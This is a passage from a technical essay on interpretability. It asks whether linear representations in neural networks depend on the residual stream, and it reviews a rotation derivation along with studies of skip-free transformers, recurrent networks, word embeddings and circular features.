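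Othello-GPT is another reason to doubt the original argument. It has an ordinary residual stream, yet a linear probe can't read disc colour from it. Addition preserves whatever a layer has written, whether or not the encoding is linear. For example, if a layer writes the day of the week as a point on a circle, the stream carries that circle forward too.

### What a skip connection does fix

Skip connections do constrain how the representation in one layer relates to the representation in the next. Take a block without a skip connection,

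$$h_{l+1} = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_l),$$

and choose any rotation matrix $Q_l$ for each layer, so that $Q_l^\top Q_l = I$. Now replace the weights with

$$W_1' = W_1 Q_l^\top, \qquad W_2' = Q_{l+1} W_2.$$

If the block receives the rotated vector $Q_l h_l$, it computes

$$Q_{l+1} W_2\,\sigma(W_1 Q_l^\top Q_l h_l) = Q_{l+1} h_{l+1}.$$

Each block's new input weights undo the previous block's rotation, and its new output weights apply a different one. If the readout undoes the last rotation, the network computes the same function as before, although each layer's activations are rotated differently.

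With a skip connection, the same change of weights produces

$$Q_l h_l + Q_{l+1} W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_l).$$

This equals $Q_{l+1}h_{l+1}$ only if $Q_l h_l = Q_{l+1} h_l$ for every activation vector $h_l$ the network produces. If those vectors span the whole space, $Q_l$ and $Q_{l+1}$ must be the same matrix. The skip path has no weights that could convert one rotation into another, so every layer must use the same rotation.

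The same reasoning applies to attention, whose query, key and value matrices can undo a rotation and whose output matrix can apply a new one. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. LayerNorm slightly restricts the possible rotations, to those that give the same result whether applied before or after it subtracts the mean.

None of this affects whether a linear probe can read a variable within a layer, because the probe's weights can rotate along with the activations. But a probe trained on one layer can fail on another. Suppose layer 3 encodes a variable $y = \pm 1$ as $(y, 0)$ and layer 4 encodes it as $(0, y)$. A new probe can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate of layer 4, but the probe from layer 3 always outputs zero there, so it does no better than chance. A steering vector from layer 3 would also change the wrong coordinate of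 layer 4.

The derivation therefore predicts that removing skip connections needn't harm linear codes within a layer, but may make their directions change from layer to layer. It shows that such changes are possible, but not whether training produces them.

### Do directions change between layers in trained networks?

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, tested this on a small scale. (This Jiang is not the author of *Refit the Probe*.) They trained two nine-layer MLPs to recognize MNIST handwritten digits, one with skip connections and one without, and compared each hidden layer with the last one using cosine similarity and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Rotating one layer relative to the other changes the cosine similarity between an image's two activation vectors, but it doesn't change CKA, because CKA compares how similar the images are to each other in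 each layer. They also applied each network's final classifier directly to each hidden layer and recorded its accuracy.

CKA followed the final classifier's accuracy in the network with skip connections but not in the one without them. Without skip connections, two layers could arrange the images similarly even though the final classifier did badly on the earlier one. Rotation between the layers would produce this pattern, because CKA ignores rotation. The same paper found that cosine similarity and CKA agreed in DeiT-S, an image transformer with skip connections, which suggests that its representations rotate little between layers.

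The low accuracy in the network without skips does not show that linear structure was lost. The final classifier is in effect a probe from another layer, and the derivation predicts that such a probe will fail. Testing linear readability would require training a new probe at each layer. The evidence for rotation is also indirect, since it comes from a mismatch between two similarity measures in a pair of small networks. A more direct test would be to fit the best rotation from each layer to the next and check whether the old probe then works.

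In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) removed skip connections from one block at a time in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector for each, much as a language model keeps one for each word. With all skip connections in place, even early and late layers have highly similar representations, as measured by CKA. The skip path also carries much of the signal. Its vectors are longer, relative to the vectors that the layers add, than those in a convolutional residual network.

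In one experiment, several vision transformers were trained from scratch, each without the skip connections in a different block. Representations were very similar among the layers before that block and among the layers after it, but there was very little similarity between the two groups. Removing the skip connections from a block in the middle of the network lowered performance by 4%, so the network could evidently keep most of its performance despite a complete break in the residual stream.

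Rotation can't explain this break, because CKA ignores rotation. But a low CKA doesn't show that linear codes were lost either. Suppose one layer holds two independent variables as $(a, b)$, both with variance 1, and the next holds them as $(a, 10b)$. The CKA between the layers is

$$\frac{1 + 10^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 10^4}} \approx 0.71,$$

although a linear probe can read both variables perfectly from either layer. The block without skips may have stretched the old representation, or it may have replaced it with something quite different. Probes for particular variables on both sides of the break could distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment compared only the overall similarity.

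### Weakening every skip connection

*Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) weakened the stream gradually throughout the network instead of cutting it at one block. The experiments mainly used masked autoencoders, in which an encoder receives part of an image and a decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. Class labels such as "dog" or "teapot" appear in neither the input nor the output, so the class of an image is somewhat like an intermediate variable, although nothing guarantees that the network computes it.

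Their encoder multiplies the vector on each skip path by a factor that falls with depth:

$$x_{l+1} = \alpha_l x_l + f_l(x_l), \qquad \alpha_l = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,l}{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of blocks and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the factor in the last one. With 12 blocks and $\alpha_{\min} = 0.6$, the factors are $29/30$, $28/30$, and so on down to $18/30$. Their product is

$$\frac{29 \times 28 \times \cdots \times 18}{30^{12}} \approx 0.047.$$

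Each block has two skip connections, one around attention and one around the MLP. If both shrink by the block's factor, the original input reaches the end of the encoder with a weight of $0.047^2 \approx 0.002$, compared with 1 in a standard encoder.

The network was trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of images. The table shows how accurately the class could be recovered from the encoder, in per cent.

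| Test | Standard skips | Decaying skips |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.4 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 83.6 | 82.9 |

The nearest-neighbour test assigns an image a class based on the 20 images whose activations are closest to its own. Irrelevant details such as texture and background affect these distances and can ruin the test, but a linear probe can give them a weight of zero. Nearest-neighbour accuracy improved much more than linear-probe accuracy, which suggests that the decay mostly removed such details. The class was already fairly easy to read linearly in the standard network, and the decay made it somewhat easier.

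This comparison is seriously confounded because the model with decay also has long skip connections from the encoder to the decoder, which the standard masked autoencoder lacks. These let the decoder get fine details from early layers, so the last encoder layer no longer has to hold them. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 classes, a linear probe scored 76.5% on the baseline, 83.6% with decay and the long connections, and only 61.5% with decay but no long connections. Decay alone therefore seems to have made the representation worse.

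The paper also tests diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. One of them, U-ViT, already has long connections between its early and late layers, so the two versions differ only in the decay. With $\alpha_{\min} = 0.7$, linear probe accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.1% on ImageNet-100 and from 62.5% to 66.9% on CIFAR-100, another image dataset. These gains are smaller than the masked autoencoder's, but they are better evidence that weakening residual connections can help a linear probe.

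Training became unstable when $\alpha_{\min}$ was 0.4 or less, and learning the factors instead of fixing them gave 79.5% on ImageNet-100, below the 83.6% from the fixed decay schedule. The constraint derived above also applies to weakened skip connections, because $\alpha_l Q_l h_l = \alpha_l Q_{l+1} h_l$ requires the two rotations to be equal whenever $\alpha_l$ is greater than zero. Layers can rotate independently only when the skip path is removed entirely.

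### Why attention fails without skip connections

Removing the skip path entirely tends to make the vectors at different positions converge, because attention replaces each one with a weighted average. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 1 and −1, and each puts a weight of 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other. After one layer they hold 0.5 and −0.5. After 12 layers they hold about 0.0002 and −0.0002, which are practically identical. In real attention the convergence can speed up, because the weights come from comparing the vectors and become more even as the vectors become more alike.

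Removing residual connections can cause rank collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) reviews a 2021 proof by Dong and colleagues that in a network made only of attention layers, the activation matrix approaches rank one doubly exponentially with depth. Rank one means that all the positions' vectors lie along a single direction. Information about variables that differ between positions is lost as this happens, so neither linear nor nonlinear probes can read them. A failed linear probe in such a network would therefore not be evidence that the variables are encoded nonlinearly.

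Cirrincione proves that skip connections generally obstruct this collapse even without MLPs. If the activation matrix $X$ has less than full rank, then for almost every such input,

$$\mathrm{rank}\big(X + \mathrm{Attention}(X)\big) > \mathrm{rank}(X).$$

But even tiny differences between positions count toward rank. In the example with two positions, a skip connection adds the old value to the average, so the difference between the positions grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, while the part they share doubles. After 12 layers, the ratio of the difference to the shared part has fallen to $0.75^{12} \approx 0.03$ of its initial value, compared with $0.5^{12} \approx 0.0002$ without the skip connection. Cirrincione also cites work showing that skip connections may fail to prevent collapse if the weights are too small.

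### Training transformers without skip connections

The problem with attention also appears in language models. In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Babariya (2026) trained GPT-style networks from scratch without one or both types of skip connection. A 10-million-parameter network learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare, and a 124-million-parameter network learned to predict the next token in web text. The table gives the best validation loss (lower is better).

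| Skip connections kept | 10M parameters | 124M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 1.50 | 4.58 |
| Attention only | 1.58 | 6.04 |
| MLP only | 3.35 | 7.57 |
| Neither | 3.36 | 7.58 |

Guessing uniformly among the 65 characters in the Shakespeare data would give a loss of $\ln 65 \approx 4.17$, so the networks without attention skips learned little. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) describes the same asymmetry in vision transformers, where training fails without skips around attention but is only modestly worse without skips around the MLPs.

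The small network that kept only its attention skips reached nearly the same loss as the full network, although it has no continuous residual stream, because the output of each MLP replaces the running vector. By the derivation above, each MLP could therefore apply a new rotation. Probing this network would show whether it still encodes its variables linearly, but Babariya measured only the loss.

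The result also varied between attempts. In Babariya's first implementation, the network with only attention skips reached a loss of 3.35, as bad as the network with no skips. This loss alone would have suggested that the MLP skips were indispensable. A second implementation brought the loss down to about 1.6, but a later attempt on different hardware averaged 2.59 over three runs. A controlled series of eight runs then produced the 1.58 in the table. The two implementations differed in several ways, and Babariya did not establish which differences mattered.

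With enough care, a transformer can manage without any skip connections. According to *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need*, an earlier method worked but needed about five times as many training steps. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained a 24-layer language model in which every attention and MLP layer replaces the previous vector. They changed three things to make this work:

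- They started the weight matrices as scaled orthogonal matrices, which preserve the relative lengths of vectors.
- They used an optimizer called KL Shampoo, which rescales updates to a whole weight matrix instead of treating each weight separately.
- They adjusted how sharply attention focuses at each depth.

On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, the model averaged 43.5%, compared with 45.2% for a model with skip connections and the same optimizer. The small gap is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because neither model was very capable. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, they scored 51.1% and 51.4%.

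The two models differed more in the distribution of their activations. In the model with skip connections, a few coordinates took extreme values, while the values in the model without them stayed close to a normal distribution. Ji and colleagues explain this using excess kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which is zero for a normal distribution. An orthogonal matrix that mixes $d$ independent coordinates reduces excess kurtosis from $\gamma$ to the order of $\gamma/d$, for the same reason that averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. A skip connection carries each coordinate forward unmixed, which preserves its extreme values.

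This result fits the idea that skip connections keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer. It doesn't show whether variables are linearly readable, because a linear probe can combine any number of coordinates. The researchers did not probe either model for intermediate variables.

### Linear probes on an encoder without skip connections

*Should We Skip Diffusion?* (Ji, Martens and Lucey, 2026) comes closest to the experiment needed to answer this question. Ji and colleagues removed the skip connections around every attention and MLP layer in a diffusion model's encoder, then trained the model from scratch on ImageNet. They compared it with a standard version by training linear probes to predict an image's class from individual encoder blocks.

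The probes were more accurate on the encoder without skip connections than on the standard one at both sizes tested (458 million and 675 million parameters). Nearest-neighbour accuracy also improved, by 9.8% at low noise and 6.4% at medium noise, although the encoder without skip connections had 12 blocks and the best standard one had 20. In the standard encoder, probe accuracy fell between the best block and the encoder's output by 7.8 points in the smaller model and 4.7 points in the larger one. Without skip connections, it fell by only 1.2 and 1.1 points.

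This is strong evidence that a transformer does not need skip connections between its blocks for an image's class to be linearly readable. There are two qualifications. The class label is one of the model's inputs during training, although the researchers left it out when they extracted the activations, so it is not a clean example of an intermediate variable. And the encoder's output is the sum of all its blocks' outputs,

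$$Z = H_0 + H_1 + \cdots + H_L,$$

which the decoder then uses.

This sum restores part of what the researchers removed. It gives gradients a direct path to every block, which may help the network learn. It also prevents the blocks' outputs from rotating independently. If each output were rotated by a different $Q_l$, the decoder would receive $\sum_l Q_l H_l$, which no single matrix could generally convert back into $Z$. The experiment therefore shows that a block doesn't need to receive a running total, but it doesn't show that linear codes would form equally well without any sum.

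Comparing the same layer in networks with and without skip connections can also mislead, because a skip connection can leave layers idle. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) built a deliberately oversized network of 128 fully connected layers to recognize handwritten digits. It was too deep to train normally, so they added one long skip connection that bypassed the first half. The network then learned, but linear probes showed that the first 64 layers carried no useful signal, even though their weights were not zero. Probe accuracy was low in those layers because the network was doing its computation elsewhere.

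### Splitting or rerouting the stream

Some recent architectures keep the idea of a residual path but change its form. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four streams, using a variant called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. If the rows of $x_l$ are the four streams, each layer computes

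$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_l + H_{\text{post}}^\top F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l).$$

The matrix $H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input for the layer $F_l$, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output among the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the old streams. Every row and column of $H_{\text{res}}$ sums to 1.

This condition on $H_{\text{res}}$ means that an ordinary residual stream still exists inside the model. Let $s_l$ be the sum of the four streams. Because the columns of $H_{\text{res}}$ sum to 1, mixing leaves this sum unchanged, so

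$$s_{l+1} = s_l + c_l\,F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l),$$

where $c_l$ is the sum of the entries of $H_{\text{post}}$. The total still grows by addition, and since the streams mix with each other, they generally have to share a single rotation. Hyper-connections are therefore a poor test of what happens without a residual stream.

Multiple residual streams make it harder to find where the model keeps a variable. Peng and colleagues set two streams to zero at one layer, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, and then restored one of the streams. With streams 0 and 1 both removed, restoring stream 0 reversed 84% of the change on average, and restoring stream 1 reversed 59%. For streams 0 and 2, the figures were 81% and 75%. The streams' contributions thus overlap considerably, though one stream in a pair can make up for more of the loss than the other.

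A variable may likewise have copies in several streams, like the duplicated variable $(y, y)$ in the previous section, so deleting its direction from one stream could prove little. The experiment tested whole streams rather than particular variables, and it has the usual drawbacks of deleting parts of a network at inference.

Attention Residuals make a larger change. As *Depth Memory* (2026) describes them, they replace the running total with a weighted average of the starting vector and all earlier layers' outputs:

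$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_{l-1}^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(q_{l-1}^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the starting vector, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_{l-1}$ is a vector that the model learns for each layer. In a standard transformer, every earlier output has a weight of exactly 1. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model with a version of this design that uses fewer resources. It adds up the outputs within each group of eight layers and applies the learned weights to these sums.

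Layers still have to share a rotation under this scheme. Their outputs are summed with weights that vary from token to token, so the next layer could not undo a different rotation for each output. But a variable no longer has to stay visible in every layer's input. Suppose layer 3 writes a variable along some direction, and its output has a weight of 0.5 in the input to layer 4, 0.01 in the input to layer 5 and 0.5 again in the input to layer 6. A probe on the input to layer 5 could easily miss the variable, although the model still stores it and uses it one layer later. Researchers who study such models should probe the stored outputs as well as each layer's input.

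### An Othello network without skip connections

The experiments so far mostly concern image classes, and none tests a variable as well defined as the Othello board. No published study appears to have retrained Othello-GPT without skip connections and then probed it. Recent work, such as *From States to Dynamics*, still uses the standard network. In that paper, separate linear probes on the residual stream scored 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after the last three blocks. The similar scores are consistent with the residual stream carrying the board forward, but a network without skip connections could produce the same scores if each block re-encoded the board along new directions.

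To tell these apart, researchers could train Othello-GPT without skip connections, using the methods that worked for language models, and check that it predicts legal moves. They could then train a new linear ownership probe at every layer, test each probe on the next layer too, and steer along the directions the probes find. If the rotation argument is right, the new probes and the steering will work, but probes applied to the next layer will often fail. It would be more surprising if the network played legally and nonlinear probes could read the board, but new linear probes could not. That would mean skip connections matter for how the network represents the board, and not only for training.

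## Do networks without a residual stream represent variables linearly?

Removing skip connections from a transformer also affects how well it trains, so the results are hard to interpret. Some networks, including word-embedding models and recurrent networks, never had a residual stream, and researchers found linear codes in them before transformers existed. These networks also differ from transformers in size, task and training, so if one of them uses a nonlinear code, the missing stream may not be the reason. A linear code is easier to interpret, because one clear case shows that a network can form one without a residual stream.

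### Directions in word vectors

A word-embedding model gives each word a vector, which it learns from how often words occur near each other. It has no stack of layers, and therefore no skip connections. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the relation

$$(w_i - w_j)^\top \tilde{w}_k = \log\frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}$$

where $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, $\tilde{w}_k$ is a second vector that word $k$ has when it serves as context, and $P_{ik}$ is the probability of finding $k$ near $i$. For example, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", while the ratio for "gas" is 0.085. The vector from "steam" to "ice" should therefore have a dot product of about 2.2 with the context vector for "solid" and −2.5 with the one for "gas". For "fashion", which has little to do with either word, the ratio is 0.96 and the dot product is close to zero.

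The same relation explains why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Suppose royalty multiplies the probability of each context word $k$ by the same factor $r_k$ for men and women. Then "king" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" both have a dot product of $\log r_k$ with the context vector for $k$. If the context vectors span the whole space, the two differences must be equal. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) develops a fuller theory along these lines, in which each word is a set of binary attributes. The theory also explains why an analogy still works when researchers remove all the word pairs for that relation from the training text.

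GloVe answered 75.0% of 19,544 analogy questions correctly. Its linear directions were partly a design choice, because Pennington and colleagues built the model around vector differences and dot products to get them. The test also made GloVe look better than it was. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that 56.72% of the test's semantic questions are about capital cities. They wrote a more balanced test with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. A GloVe model they trained scored 80.4% on the old test but only 28.5% on the new one.

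Accuracy varied widely between relations. A simpler model based on word counts found a country's capital 77% of the time and a noun's regular plural 71% of the time, but it never found an animal's shelter (such as "den" for "fox"). A wrong answer doesn't prove that the vectors lack the relation, because the correct word has to be the nearest of about 300,000. For example, when asked for the colour of a potato, these models tended to answer "potatoes". Still, even a model designed to represent relations as linear directions does so cleanly for only some of them.

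Word vectors are also limited evidence about intermediate variables, because the model looks up a vector for each word and, unlike a recurrent network, doesn't compute anything from a sequence of words.

### Running totals in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a state vector, which it updates at every step. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update is

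$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the new content, $z_t$ is a vector of gates between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The first term carries the old state forward, much like the weakened skip connections in the previous section. A single-layer GRU therefore has no residual stream running through layers, but it does have a partly additive path through time.

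In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained GRUs with 15 units to evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). One way to do this is to work out each bracket separately, so that the network holds 2 − 3 = −1 after reading the 3. Another is to keep a running total for the whole expression, which at that point is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

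They trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict the running total and the value inside the current bracket from the state of their best GRU after every symbol. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the true running total but only 0.52 with the true bracket value. To keep a running total, the network also has to track whether to add or subtract the next number. A linear probe predicted this with 98% to 100% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

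The add-or-subtract variable is better evidence than the running total. The network's linear output layer had to produce the final total, so it is not surprising that a linear probe could read a running total along the way. But the network never had to output whether it was adding or subtracting. The running-total account is also only approximate, since the probes did badly on expressions with brackets nested to the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). Hupkes and colleagues did not test whether changing these variables changed the answer.

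The same paper includes a network with no skip path at all, even through time. This network, a TreeRNN, receives the bracket structure as part of its input and combines two values and an operator with

$$p = \tanh\big(W[x_1; x_2; x_3] + b\big).$$

Each vector has only two entries. Six of the eight networks learned to identify which of two expressions was larger, or whether they were equal, with 98% to 99% accuracy.

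One network's vectors had only two entries, so the researchers could plot them directly. Expressions whose final operation was addition lay along a vertical line, and those ending in subtraction lay along a horizontal one. An expression's position on its line must encode its value, because the vector is all the network passes to the next step. That step first multiplies the vector by a matrix, which maps expressions from both lines into the same small subspace. The network therefore appears to read the results of its sub-calculations linearly. These results are true intermediate variables in a network without skip connections, although the evidence comes from plots of one tiny network and not from probe scores or steering.

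### A code based on size instead of direction

Recurrent networks can also learn nonlinear codes. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás et al. (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. The symbols are not intermediate variables, because they appear in the input and the output. But the task still shows how a network stores several variables at once, because the GRU must hold the whole sequence in a single state vector before repeating it.

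The smallest networks stored every symbol along the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and marked its position by the size of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network reads it by peeling off one layer at a time. They illustrate it with a toy model that shrinks each new symbol by a factor of 0.4. With three positions, the state is

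$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3.$$

Suppose there are two symbols, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$. The sequence ABA gives

$$h = (1,0) + (0,0.4) + (0.16,0) = (1.16, 0.4).$$

To repeat the sequence, the network does the following:

1. The first entry is larger, so it outputs A. It then subtracts $(1,0)$, leaving $(0.16, 0.4)$.
2. The second entry is now larger, so it outputs B. It subtracts $(0, 0.4)$, leaving $(0.16, 0)$.
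3. The first entry is larger again, so it outputs A.

This works because the later symbols together never outweigh the current one. The network must also receive each symbol it outputs as its next input, which determines what it subtracts.

A linear probe can't do the peeling. The two entries of $h$ always add up to 1.56, so all the information is in their difference:

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
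|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry minus second | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

A linear probe for one position can only apply a cutoff on this scale. A cutoff at zero always classifies the first symbol correctly. From left to right, the second symbol is A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, so the best cutoff gets only six of the eight sequences right. The third symbol alternates, so the best cutoff gets only five right.

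The positions don't have separate subspaces either. Replacing A with B adds $(-1, 1)$ in the first position, $(-0.4, 0.4)$ in the second and $(-0.16, 0.16)$ in the third. These vectors all point the same way, so any subspace that contains one contains the others.

In this code, a researcher can change the second symbol by adding a fixed vector but cannot read it with a linear probe. The definition of linear representation used here requires both, so the second symbol is not linearly represented. The toy model builds its state only by addition, $h_{t+1} = h_t + s_t x_t$, where $s_t$ is the current scale. This state is a residual stream through time, but a linear probe cannot read most of its contents.

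### Missing skip connections or too little room?

Csordás and colleagues tested which code the trained networks used by editing the networks' states and checking whether they repeated the sequence with the intended changes. They first tested whether each position had its own subspace. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. To change the symbol in a position, they copied that position's coordinates from the state for another sequence. A second version assigned coordinates to pairs of neighbouring symbols.

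The third edit tested for the onion code. It learned one vector $E$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and then computed

$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}\big).$$

The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over five training runs. The linear probe was trained to decode the whole sequence from the state.

| Width of state | Task accuracy | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Linear probe | Onion edit |
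|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 31 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 89 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The two smallest networks solve the task, but only the onion edit reliably changes their memories. In networks with a width of 512 or more, each position has its own subspace, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Networks of intermediate width seem to store pairs of symbols, which helps because the symbol just repeated then indicates the next one.

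The gates' behavior is consistent with this. In a network of width 64, all the gates close gradually over the sequence, so each new symbol is stored with a smaller magnitude than the last. In a network of width 1,024, different gates close sharply at different times, so each position gets its own set of coordinates.

The onion edit also works on the large networks, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses the onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can learn a different decay rate for each coordinate and so imitate gates that close one after another. The failure of the linear edits on the small networks is stronger evidence for the onion code. A general nonlinear probe also fails on the small networks. At width 64 it decodes just 4% of sequences, while a probe designed to peel off layers decodes 97%, so a nonlinear probe can fail even when the variable is present.

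All these networks have the same architecture, so the lack of a residual stream can't explain why the small ones use a different code from the large ones. Limited width is a more natural explanation. Storing each position separately requires a network to distinguish 30 × 9 = 270 combinations of symbol and position, while the onion code needs only 30 directions at nine sizes.

Width is only part of the explanation. GRUs trained without receiving their own outputs while repeating the sequence cannot peel, yet at width 64 they still solved the task. A linear probe read 89% of sequences in these networks, compared with 1% in the GRUs that received their outputs, and editing a subspace for each pair worked 95% of the time. So a network of this size has room for a linear code, and it learned the onion code only when it could peel off one symbol at a time. At width 48, the networks without this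 feedback did not learn the task well.

The experiment doesn't show whether a residual stream would have prevented the onion code in the narrow networks, though the toy model suggests that addition alone would not have prevented it. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes, because large language models represent a huge number of features in a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test this. They also note that the code suits sequences that a network reads back in order or in reverse, but would work poorly as memory if the network needed to look up any item at any time.

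### Modular multiplication without attention or skip connections

Transformers often learn modular arithmetic by placing numbers on circles. In multiplication modulo 5, for example, each nonzero number is a power of 2, since $1 = 2^0$, $2 = 2^1$, $4 = 2^2$ and $3 = 2^3$ (because 8 leaves remainder 3). Two numbers can therefore be multiplied by adding their exponents. If an exponent of 1 corresponds to a quarter turn, then 2 is at 90° and 4 is at 180°. Adding these angles gives 270°, the position of their product, 3. A network can store each angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, often at several frequencies. Researchers call these sines and cosines Fourier features.

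In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied multiplication modulo numbers such as 165, where the method needs an extension because some numbers have no inverse. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165, and each class has its own circles. In a one-layer transformer, a few frequencies explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the embeddings of each of the five largest classes. Features built from these frequencies explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the output scores, depending on the class. They describe this evidence as correlational because they did not intervene on the features.

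They also trained a network with no attention and no residual stream. It joins the embeddings of the two numbers into one vector, passes this through an MLP with ReLU, and sends the result straight to the unembedding:

$$\text{scores} = W_U W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{in}}[e_a; e_b]\big).$$

This network generalized faster than the transformer and performed equally well. It had an advantage because its MLP received both numbers at once, while the transformer had to use attention to bring them together.

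The result shows that a network can learn modular multiplication without a residual stream, but not how that network represents the numbers. All the Fourier measurements in the paper come from the transformer, so the skip-free network might use the same circles or another method. Checking would be easy because the clearest measurements concern the embeddings and the output scores, which both networks have.

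### Circles with and without a residual stream

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the large language models GPT-2, Mistral and Llama also represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. At many layers of Mistral and Llama, these circles appear in the two directions along which the activations vary most.

The residual stream does not cause these circles, because they also appear in word embeddings. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found them in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and traced them to a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If this holds exactly, the table of co-occurrences between months has the same row repeated with a shift of one place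 each time. Sine and cosine waves are the eigenvectors of any such table, and embedding models learn the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The vector for month $m$ is then

$$w_m = \Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; \dots\Big)$$

up to a constant. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first two entries dominate and form a circle.

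The circle remained even when the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months. Other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", still carry information about the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models' representations of celestial objects lie on a sphere.

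Whether a circle counts as linear depends on the variable. A linear classifier can identify every month, because each month's vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other point on the circle. A linear probe can also read the sine and cosine of the month's angle. Under the definition used here, the month therefore has a linear representation in a two-dimensional subspace. The onion code is different because most of its stored symbols are not linearly readable.

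A linear probe can't read the month's number, from 1 to 12, exactly from the two coordinates alone, because any weighted sum of them is a wave that rises and falls once a year instead of increasing steadily from January to December. For closely spaced points around the year, such a sum explains at most $6/\pi^2 \approx 61\%$ of the variance in their position. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can do better by also using the faster waves, and that its error shrinks towards zero as it uses more of them.

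"One month later" also has no single direction. The vector from January to February is at right angles to the one from April to May and opposite to the one from July to August, which gives an abstraction score of −1. A residual stream therefore doesn't guarantee that a variable has one fixed direction, even when the variable is easy to read.

A model may have a circle without using it to calculate. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but fails at questions such as which month comes four months after January. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on similar questions. The model answered every question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% when the answer fell past December. If it were rotating around the circle, both kinds of question should be equally easy. The paper concludes that the model instead converts the problem into base-10 addition.

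## Does it matter whether the model uses attention?

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. If linear codes depend on attention, they should weaken or disappear in models that carry information forward another way. The main alternatives are older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), and newer ones, such as Mamba and RWKV.

### Three ways to carry information forward

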